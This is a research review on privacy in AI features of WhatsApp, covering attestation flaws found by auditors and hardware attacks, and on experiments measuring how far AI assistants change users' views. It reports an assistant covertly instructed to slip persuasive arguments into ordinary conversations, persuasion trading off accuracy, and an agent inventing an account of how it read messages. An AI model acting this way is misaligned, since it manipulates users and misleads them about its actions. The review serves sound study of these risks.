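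4. Before it sends any messages, the phone requires proof of which software is running on the server, a procedure called attestation. An AMD processor in the server signs a report that contains a checksum of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. The signed material also includes a random number from the phone, so an old report won't work. The phone checks the result against signatures from Cloudflare, a second outside company, which keeps a log of the software Meta has declared. If the check fails, the phone sends nothing.

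5. The phone encrypts the messages with a temporary key that only it and the chosen server hold. The server decrypts and processes them in a trusted execution environment, meaning sealed hardware whose operator should be unable to read the data inside. The language models run on Nvidia chips with similar protection.

6. The server encrypts the answer, returns it and keeps no copy of the messages. Since it remembers nothing between requests, the phone has to send the earlier part of a conversation again with each new question.

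For some features, the phone connects directly to a server Meta has chosen, and Meta may then see the user's address, which is otherwise protected. The messages remain encrypted.

Web search is a larger exception. The models are limited to their training data, so a question about recent events may require a search. The model then writes a query and sends it in plain text to Meta, which passes it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each question to five queries, and it does not attach the user's identity. Users can see the queries and turn searching off. But questions about a candidate or a newly approved drug are especially likely to need a search, so part of what a user asks about them may leave the sealed system.

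### What users still have to trust

Two security firms examined Private Processing before its launch, and both found ways that Meta or an attacker could have defeated it. Bakos Lang and colleagues recorded 21 problems in a review that took 115 person-days. One problem, in the second step above, was that Meta distributed the encryption keys itself and could have used them to violate users' privacy. Meta moved the task to an outside company after the auditors objected.

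The other firm recorded 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains how some of them worked. The server loaded certain settings after the processor had taken its checksum of the software. A malicious employee at Meta could have used those settings to load a program that copied every message, and users' phones would still have accepted the server as genuine. The attestation reports also lacked the random number from the phone, so anyone who broke into one server could have saved its report and keys, set up a fake server elsewhere, and kept receiving people's messages.

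Meta corrected these faults. According to Trail of Bits, it fixed 16 of the 28 problems completely and four partly before launch, and decided not to fix eight minor ones. The audits make the system more credible than a promise alone would. They also show that details missing from Meta's general description could undo the whole guarantee, and Meta has changed and extended the software since then.

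Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that users must still rely on Meta to guard its signing keys, to put nothing malicious in the parts outsiders cannot inspect, and not to collude with Fastly or Cloudflare. The WhatsApp app's source code is not public, though specialists can analyse the finished program. Meta says it will let eligible researchers examine the server software, but it keeps the language models and their system prompts (standing instructions to the model) private.

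This last gap matters most for influence. The phone can confirm that the server is running a model and instructions that Meta has registered, but the check does not show which advice they make more likely. Private Processing could therefore keep a conversation completely confidential while the assistant steered every user toward the same view.

The hardware is another weak point. In October 2025 researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server places a device between its processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker can extract secret keys from AMD's protected systems and use stolen keys to get around Nvidia's protection. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents an attack on AMD's third-generation server chips that needs only software. An attacker who can run code on the chip's security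 processor can extract its root secret and forge the reports that are supposed to prove a server genuine.

Neither result means that anyone has read WhatsApp messages this way. Meta now publishes a list of the servers that phones may accept, so keys from a chip bought elsewhere should be useless. An attacker would need to compromise one of Meta's own machines, and the relay makes it hard to direct a particular person's request to that machine. But insiders at Meta would have the best access, and they are the people the system most needs to keep out, because it is meant to exclude Meta. Attackers may also learn something from the size and timing of encrypted traffic. Bakos Lang and colleagues consider some risk of this kind unavoidable.

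If the protection works, it also makes the assistant harder to supervise. eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinise an AI when its maker cannot see what users asked. Automated checks can still run inside the sealed hardware, but if Incognito Chat gave thousands of people the same bad advice about a vaccine, Meta couldn't discover it by reading their conversations.

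### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Most of these features use Meta's own assistant, and Meta has tried to keep competing assistants off WhatsApp. Other companies had offered chatbots through WhatsApp's service for businesses, and users could message them like any other contact. In October 2025 Meta changed the service's terms to exclude these chatbots, and the European Commission opened a competition investigation. Meta then offered to readmit rivals for a fee. The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said the fee was too high for rivals to sustain (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

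On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore access while the investigation continues. The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) reports that Meta had five working days to comply and had to provide the access for free. The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the case, whichever comes first, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal, objecting that some of the world's largest companies would get a paid service for free.

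The Commission published its full reasoning in October. It rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The decision is temporary and does not settle whether Meta broke the law.

The order could give users in the EU more AI assistants to choose from inside the app where they already talk to their families. It does not give the rivals access to those conversations. A chatbot's maker receives what a user sends to the chatbot and can normally read it, just as it could in its own app.

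### Agents with access to messages

A personal agent is an assistant that can act through the user's apps and accounts. The user can give it permission to read messages directly, so it may not need anyone to copy them in. End-to-end encryption does not prevent this, because the phone has to decrypt a message to display it, and software with access to the screen or notifications can then read it.

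A Reuters investigation from November found that Meta's agent, Muse, could read messages from Signal, an encrypted messaging app, without connecting to it (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Meta Muse AI Read Signal Chats Through Android and Mac Permissions*). Muse read them through notifications on Android phones and permissions on Mac computers. Even someone who chose Signal carefully may therefore have their messages read by an agent that another person in the conversation installed.

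A less certain accusation came earlier, in September 2026, when the columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse had read his private messages without permission. TechRadar repeated the claim in *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*. Meta denied that this had happened without his consent. Reece (2026), a software developer, tested the claim in *Muse privacy and trust* by writing code that tried to open the message database on his own Mac. The operating system blocked the code unless the user had granted full disk access. Reece concluded that Muse probably could not have read the database without permission, though he couldn't reconstruct what had happened on Aten's computer. He also found that Muse had made up its first explanation of how it got the messages, so asking an agent what it has read is not a reliable check.

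Meta's Muse AI may later gain direct access to WhatsApp. Jagran's *WhatsApp में अब AI भी पढ़ेगा आपके पर्सनल मैसेज?* reported in October that unreleased code pointed to a feature that would let Muse reach encrypted chat history after the user set a PIN. Pratahkal's *WhatsApp में जुड़ सकता है Meta का Muse AI* (2026) noted that there was no official confirmation. Companies often test code for features they never release, so this is evidence only of an experiment. WhatsApp's chief executive, Kunal Shah, said in November that personal messages would stay end-to-end encrypted as the company added more AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *WhatsApp To Use AI To Save Time, Privacy Unchanged* (2026). The feature could be consistent with that statement, because an agent can read messages on a user's device without weakening their encryption in transit.

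An agent of this kind would also overcome one of the main handicaps of an AI adviser, which is that it knows little about the people around the user. Walsh (2026) claims in a hostile opinion piece, *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network*, that Muse builds profiles of users' relationships, and that these cover people who never installed it. If this is right, Muse could base its advice on what a user's sister or friends have written, and they would have no say in it.

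The table compares these placements. "Protected" means that Meta cannot read the conversation if Private Processing works as the company describes.

| Placement | Who starts it | Who sees the answer | Whether others know AI was involved | What the provider can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate assistant app | The user | The user | Only if the user tells them | Usually the whole conversation |
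| Companion app | The user, or sometimes the app | The user | Only if the user tells them | Usually the whole conversation |
| Meta AI in a WhatsApp group | Any member who tags it | The whole group | Yes | The question and answer, but not the rest of the chat |
| ChatGPT group chat | A user invites the others, and the assistant may reply unasked | The whole group | Yes | The whole conversation |
| WhatsApp summary | One member | That member | Only if the member tells them | Protected |
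| WhatsApp writing suggestion | The writer | The writer, while others see the message as sent | Only if the writer tells them | Protected |
| Side Chat (in testing in July 2026) | One member | That member | Only if the member tells them | Protected, according to Meta's plans |
| Incognito Chat | The user | The user | Only if the user tells them | Protected, except for web searches |
| Rival chatbot on WhatsApp | The user | The user | Only if the user tells them | Usually the whole conversation with the chatbot |
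| Personal agent such as Muse | The user grants access, and the agent may then act alone | The user, and anyone the agent writes to | Often only if the user tells them | Whatever the agent sends to the company's servers, which may include friends' messages |

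## How far conversations with AI change users' views

An assistant's views can spread through a private trust network only if the assistant first influences its user. That influence depends on how much a persuasive conversation changes the user's mind and how often such conversations happen. Most experiments have measured only the first. Researchers pay people to talk to an AI that openly argues for a position (overt persuasion), which guarantees the conversation, and the effects are large by the standards of political communication. Outside experiments, people seldom raise politics with an assistant. When researchers had an assistant slip arguments into ordinary conversations for eight weeks (stealth persuasion), users' views barely changed.

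### What overt persuasion achieves

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest study of overt persuasion. UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The preprint counts 76,977 participants by adding up the samples of three studies. A summary of the published version gives 42,357, perhaps because many people took part more than once.

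In the average condition, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to the AI's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them by almost 12 points. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word model-written message. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But the gain from conversation in the UK study was only three or four points, which a smaller experiment could easily miss.

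Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates in three national elections, where many voters had already made up their minds. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the US experiment randomly assigned 2,306 citizens to a chatbot arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts this at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

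Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports larger effects among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. The effect was largest among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, an issue on which most voters probably had less settled opinions.

People can come to like a candidate more without changing their vote. In the United States, the share of participants who said they would vote for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 percentage points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. In Canada, it rose by about 5 points for Mark Carney and, when the chatbot was allowed to use facts, by 7 for Pierre Poilievre. These figures reflect intentions that participants stated right after the conversation.

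*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared conversations with AI to real campaign advertisements. Support for making immigrants without legal status eligible for in-state college tuition rose by 20 percentage points after a conversation with an AI and by 13.5 after a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, the AI shifted views by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. This comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers took the advertisement figure from an earlier study.

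These numbers look much bigger than those from the US election partly because Chen and colleagues counted everyone who moved from non-support to support, however small the change in their view. The AI also had several minutes of each participant's attention, while the video had less than one. But a conversation requires people's cooperation, while an advertisement can reach people who never asked to see it.

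### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner in the text chat was a person or an AI.

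The table gives the results on political opinions. The middle column shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Effect on opinion | Lead of unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
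| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 9.7 | 4.2 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They wrote longer messages afterwards and made more factual claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers estimated each person's ability separately, none of the human persuaders scored higher than the AI.

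The AI also raised more money than the canvassers. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser added about 7 pence to the average donation, and talking to the AI added about 21 pence. This AI had instructions to seek donations, unlike the one in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, which did not raise giving.

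### Why the AI wins

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned models one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, the largest gain of any strategy. Moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. So did deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal experiences. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In Canada, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to avoid facts. Those chatbots raised the share intending to vote for Poilievre by 2.5 points, compared with 7.2 points without that instruction, but the instruction made no clear difference for Carney.

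The instruction does not help every model. Chen and colleagues used the same wording and found that it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13, but slightly increased the effect of the other models they tested in that experiment. This result covers only one prompt, however, and models can include many claims without being told to.

AI can supply claims far faster than any person. In the 2026 contests, elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Over a whole conversation, the AI wrote roughly 1,900 words and a coached debater fewer than 300. To test whether this explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI's messages to about the debaters' length and speed. Under these limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

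The limit also reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and said they learned less from it. Their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell only about half as far.

Because the researchers assigned the limit at random, this is strong evidence that throughput (how much text the AI can produce in a given time) causes the lead. They changed speed and length together, so the experiment does not show which matters more. It is also unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

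An AI's claims can persuade people without being true. In the 2025 study, 81% of the AI's claims were broadly accurate, but the share fell when models tried hardest to inform. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one told to use facts, so falsehood itself does not seem to persuade people. Accuracy may fall because a model that needs 30 arguments runs out of good ones.

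Users have difficulty noticing false claims. In the 2026 contests, whether participants thought their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that even a fully accurate answer can mislead by leaving things out.

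Tailoring messages to the user increased persuasion much less than supplying information did. When the models in the 2025 study received participants' own explanations of their views, or were trained on data that included details such as age and party, their persuasive effect rose by 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point. This is some evidence against the one-step account of influence, in which an assistant persuades by fitting its message to the individual. But an assistant can learn far more about a user over months of use than these models were given.

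Like the debaters, a woman texting her brother about a vaccine types slowly and knows only so many facts. Her advantage is that he knows her, whereas the people in the contests were all strangers to one another. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom their audience already trusts. The contests show that AI argues better than expert strangers in text, but not whether it can out-argue an opinion leader.

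### Arguing back

People resist persuasion partly by thinking of objections, which takes time. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages left participants less opportunity to evaluate its claims and argue against them. Consistent with this, participants in the experiments by Chen and colleagues typed a median of 68 words, while the chatbots wrote 614 in the first and 757 in the second. But paid participants may also write little because they want to finish, so short replies are weak evidence that they had no objections.

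Older research on persuasion suggests that people lose a view sooner if they accepted it without examining it. Hackenburg and colleagues could check this by contacting participants in the opinion contests again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to detect. The AI kept 14% of its original effect and the humans 5%, so the AI's influence mostly faded, but no faster than theirs. People may still argue back less against an AI, but these results don't show the faster fading that would have made that less worrying.

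Warnings give people a reason to look for objections. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short notice on 3,208 Americans. The notice said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can instruct them to persuade or to present one side of an issue. Participants then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. If a participant had a clear position, the AI argued against it.

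Participants who received no warning moved about 8 points toward the AI's side. Warnings reduced this shift by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Also telling participants which side the AI would take worked no better than the general notice. Overall trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, which suggests that people became more careful about this kind of conversation without rejecting the technology.

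Suspicion of a particular model may have a similar effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison report in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) that an AI persuades less when people think it is politically biased. However, neither suspicion nor a warning prevents persuasion entirely. Lin's participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their views.

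The notice used by Orchinik and Rand also had the advantage of being read just before a single political conversation, which would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. Someone who has seen the same notice in an app every day for a year may stop reading it, and people asking for medical advice may think it does not apply to them.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied how much an assistant could persuade users when the users chose the topics. They built an assistant that resembled ChatGPT, with web search, voice and a phone app, and emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to recruit users. People who already used another assistant could import a document describing their preferences.

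For four weeks in the summer of 2026, participants used the new assistant for everyday tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. The researchers wanted it to feel familiar before it began to persuade them, since most experiments use a chatbot that is new to participants. Average trust in the assistant rose a little during this period, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

In August, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. For 1,422 people, the assistant began covertly arguing against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone whether or not they work. If they had no view either way, the side it argued was chosen at random. A control group of 1,106 kept an unmodified assistant. The remaining 632 also kept an unmodified assistant for eight weeks, but in the final survey they had one conversation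 with a separate chatbot that openly tried to persuade them about basic income. Everyone could earn $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give stealth persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have fixed opinions about it, politicians in both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it can come up in conversations about jobs, money or AI. The researchers secretly instructed the assistant to watch for such moments and add one or two sentences for or against the policy, at most once in a conversation and "only when it fits organically."

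The researchers expected almost everyone in the stealth group to encounter the subject of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to the daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for users in all three groups. By the end, the assistant had mentioned basic income at least once to 60% of the stealth group. It brought up the policy in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

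After eight weeks, the stealth group's views had moved 0.034 standard deviations (SD) in the intended direction, compared with people who had used the unmodified assistant (95% interval: zero to 0.069). The single overt conversation moved views by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. When a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month was asked in yes-or-no form, the overt conversation changed support by 21 percentage points. Stealth persuasion changed it by an estimated 1 point, which is indistinguishable from no change. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the stealth effect was growing.

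The stealth group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant seemed biased (by about 0.12 SD) or was trying to persuade them (by about 0.13 SD). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it about as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages during the study.

### How much low exposure explains

The figure of 0.034 SD is an average over the whole stealth group, including people who never encountered an argument about basic income. If those people's views did not change, then:

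average effect = share exposed × effect on those exposed

The effect on an exposed person is therefore 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.057 SD. Velez and colleagues estimate 0.068 SD because they count people as exposed only if they had a conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side, and it sometimes mentioned the policy without doing so. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people exposed in this sense by 51 percentage points, so the divisor is 0.51 instead of 0.60.

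Low exposure accounts for only part of the gap between the stealth and overt effects. If a passing remark were as persuasive as an overt conversation, reaching 60% of the group would have produced an average effect of about 0.22 SD (0.60 × 0.36). The actual effect was less than a sixth of that. Even the top of the 95% interval for the effect on exposed people, 0.136 SD, is well below half the overt effect.

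Most of the difference must therefore come from what happened when the assistant did raise the subject. In a typical conversation, it wrote 54 words in sentences naming basic income, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Those sentences were also part of an answer about something else, so users could read the part they had asked for and ignore the rest. Repetition did not make up for this. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their views did not change more.

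Timing made the gap look somewhat larger than it was. The researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, whereas a remark from the stealth assistant could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had given the assistant an opening to make such a remark in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those exposed was 0.14 SD, still only two-fifths of the overt effect. This estimate is only suggestive, because these people selected themselves by what they talked about.

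The overt effect would have faded too. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first stealth effect was so small. If the overt effect had shrunk at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o in 2025, between 0.13 and 0.15 SD would have remained after a month. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from a different country and different issues, but it suggests that one real argument would still have had about four times the effect of eight weeks of asides.

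### From experiments to everyday use

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an overt argument. Hackenburg and colleagues had already written in 2025 that it was unclear whether people would sustain demanding political discussions with AI outside a study. Felix Simon, whom Velez and colleagues cite on how rarely opportunities for persuasion may arise, told readers of *Transformer* in September 2026 not to panic yet.

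Figures on ordinary use suggest that politics makes up a small share of people's conversations with AI assistants. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues together came up in 5.75%. At those rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would raise a political or social question about 30 times a year and discuss elections fewer than three times. These are averages, and people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably more interested in it than most, which tends to make their opinions harder to change.

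The experiment covered only one issue over eight weeks, and some features of its design probably made stealth persuasion look more effective than it would be in practice. Participants earned money for using the assistant, and the researchers kept giving them more reasons to talk about the economy. On abortion or immigration, an assistant would have had fewer opportunities to persuade users, and their opinions would have been firmer.

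Other features of the study may have made the effect look weaker. A company determined to persuade users could train a model to do so instead of only adding an instruction, or steer its choice of sources, and it could continue for years. The participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, so some may have been on their guard. Velez and colleagues note that even an effect this small could matter in a close election.

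The chatbot in the experiment never forced the subject into a conversation. A blunter chatbot could reach every user, but users would notice. Grok did this in May 2025, when it inserted claims about South Africa into unrelated conversations. Participants in the experiment rated the overt chatbot as far more biased than the stealth one. Velez and colleagues also generated overt replies to messages that users had sent the stealth assistant, and a model trained to predict people's preferences scored the overt replies lower. Users can leave an assistant that keeps changing the subject, so a company has a commercial reason to avoid this.

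None of these obstacles applies when the user asks for advice. Someone who asks an assistant whether to accept a job, vaccinate a child or support a ballot measure has already raised the subject, whereas the stealth chatbot had to wait for an opening. They also expect a full answer, so the assistant can give all its arguments without seeming pushy.

A pilot that Velez and colleagues ran in July 2026, before the main experiment, comes closer to this situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, the assistant had secret instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the rest it gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 SD. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD, and after nine weeks it was too small to detect.

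The assistant hid its aim in both the pilot and the main experiment, yet the pilot's effect was about five times as large as the one on basic income. Secrecy therefore does not seem to explain why eight weeks of persuasion had so little effect. The comparison is rough, because the issues differed and the researchers had not registered the pilot's analysis in advance. But it suggests that covert influence works much better when the conversation is already about the subject.

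People normally bring up their health, work or relationships with an assistant themselves, and most participants in the advice trial by Luettgau and colleagues said they had followed the assistant's suggestions. Assistants have few openings to change users' views, but this protects users mainly on subjects they don't bring up, and does little to protect them on the everyday questions people have always taken to someone they know.

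## Whether attachment to an AI companion adds influence

Someone who talks to an AI every evening about work or a failing marriage gives it many of the openings that the stealth chatbot lacked. Some users also grow fond of the AI they confide in, and a common worry is that this fondness makes them easier to steer. The worry assumes that people become attached to AI companions, meaning conversational AI they use for friendship, romance or emotional support, and that an attached user changes their views more than a stranger would after the same conversation. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) rightly treats relationship-seeking and persuasion as separate capabilities of a model. Experiments support the first claim well, but the few direct tests of the second have given it little support so far.

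### How many people use AI for companionship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) has the best British figures, from a survey of 2,028 UK adults run before an experiment. In the past year, 33% of respondents had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support, and 8% of all respondents did so weekly and 4% daily. Of those who had turned to AI for these purposes, 68% had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. Younger people and heavy users of AI were more likely to have sought this kind of support. The sample matched the census on age, gender and race, but it was recruited through a website that pays people to take part in studies, so respondents probably use computers more than average.

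Kirk and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the charity Common Sense Media that puts companion use among US teenagers as high as 70%. They also cite an estimate that services such as Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI together have hundreds of millions of users. Neither number measures attachment, because a teenager who once tried a chatbot in Snapchat and one who confides in Replika every night can both count as users.

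### Four weeks with a friendlier model

Kirk and colleagues wanted to change how much a model sought a relationship while keeping everything else about it the same. They could have written instructions telling it to be friendly, but users can talk a model out of such instructions. Instead they altered its internal processing. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a list of the same length, *v*, that pushes the model's replies toward relationship-seeking, and added a multiple of it at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model:

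new activations = original activations + λ·*v*

The experiments used five settings of λ, from −1 to +1, so the researchers could measure a dose-response curve. At +1, the model joked, described feelings, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the user's life. At 0 it behaved as usual, and at −1 it was cold and formal.

In the main trial, participants from the survey talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and a follow-up a month later, bringing the total to 3,534. The researchers also randomly assigned whether each person discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

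The table compares all relationship-seeking versions (λ above zero) with all relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero) in the four-week trial. Each measure runs from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| The model was engaging | +7.4 |
| The model was likeable | +5.4 |
| The model was helpful | +0.2 (no reliable difference) |
| They felt connected and understood | +10.3 |
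| They were sad when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| They relied on the model | +2.7 |
| They were comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| They saw the model as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| They expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth the difference had fallen to 4 points. Over the same month, participants felt less understood but sadder at parting, and most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose the model. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction, and 23% of participants showed it individually. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more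 person would develop the pattern. If the conversations were also about personal matters, the figure was one in 11.

Because participants may exaggerate feelings of attachment in a questionnaire, the researchers also tested whether they would give up time for the model. At the end, participants could leave immediately or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the model, and 44% stayed. The odds of staying were about twice as high as among people who had talked to the model only once, but participants were not randomly assigned to the trials.

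Relationship-seeking models slightly improved users' mood after conversations, but after a month they had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 SD) or on loneliness and social connection (0.04 SD). People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy.

Attachment was strongest at a moderate setting of +0.5, and the most intense version put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale. The typical 2025 model scored about +0.28, so an ordinary assistant was already fairly close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

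### Attachment to one AI or to any AI

According to Stehr and colleagues, parasocial opinion leadership depends on trust in a particular figure. It therefore matters whether companion users are attached to one AI or would feel much the same about another.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 people who already had an AI companion. For four weeks, 110 of them also talked once a week to a generic chatbot that the researchers supplied. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companion. From the third week their ratings of the two began to converge, and how they saw their companion strongly predicted how they saw the generic chatbot. Perhaps bonds with chatbots form quickly, or perhaps some people relate to any chatbot in the same way. The study had no comparison group without companions, so it cannot separate these explanations. Both suggest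 that the particular AI matters less than its users may think.

Memory also contributed less than one might expect, given that companies promote it as the way an assistant gets to know its user. In *Tailored to you*, researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some had a model that remembered earlier sessions, some had one that knew their answers to a long questionnaire, and the rest had one that knew nothing about them. Closeness depended more on repeated conversations than on what the model knew. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants clearly noticed when the model had memory, but memory mostly had no effect beyond making the model seem a little more like a friend. People still found relationship-seeking versions without memory more personalised than the colder versions. A few weeks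 may be too short for memory to matter, since a model would have far more to remember after a year of confidences.

Knowing that the other party is a machine may also limit attachment. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) found that AI produced more closeness than human partners only when the AI was labelled as human.

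### Direct tests of warmth and persuasion

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues showed that people change their minds after talking to an unfamiliar AI. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgement after about five minutes. To show that attachment adds influence, a study therefore has to find a larger effect than an unfamiliar chatbot produces with the same arguments.

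Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) came closest to this comparison in *Personalized to Persuade*. They asked 407 people in the UK to imagine a flood-prone city planning a system of automatic barriers. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated. Everyone got the same counterarguments, from one of four versions of the assistant. A warm version praised their questions and used emojis, a tailored version explained things through the participant's job, studies or hobbies, a third did both, and a plain version did neither.

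The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts most. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, while adding both left it about the same. Decisions did not depend on the version. In every group, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

The results on trust do not fit well with the idea that fondness persuades. Neither warmth nor tailoring raised trust in the assistant. People who trusted its competence more lost more confidence in the experts, whereas people who trusted it more emotionally lost less. The researchers measured trust after the decision, so these are only correlations. More seriously, emojis and compliments in one short conversation are a friendly manner, which is far short of a friendship. The stakes were also fictional, and Yazan and colleagues point to earlier work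 in which warmth affected people mainly when they were uncertain.

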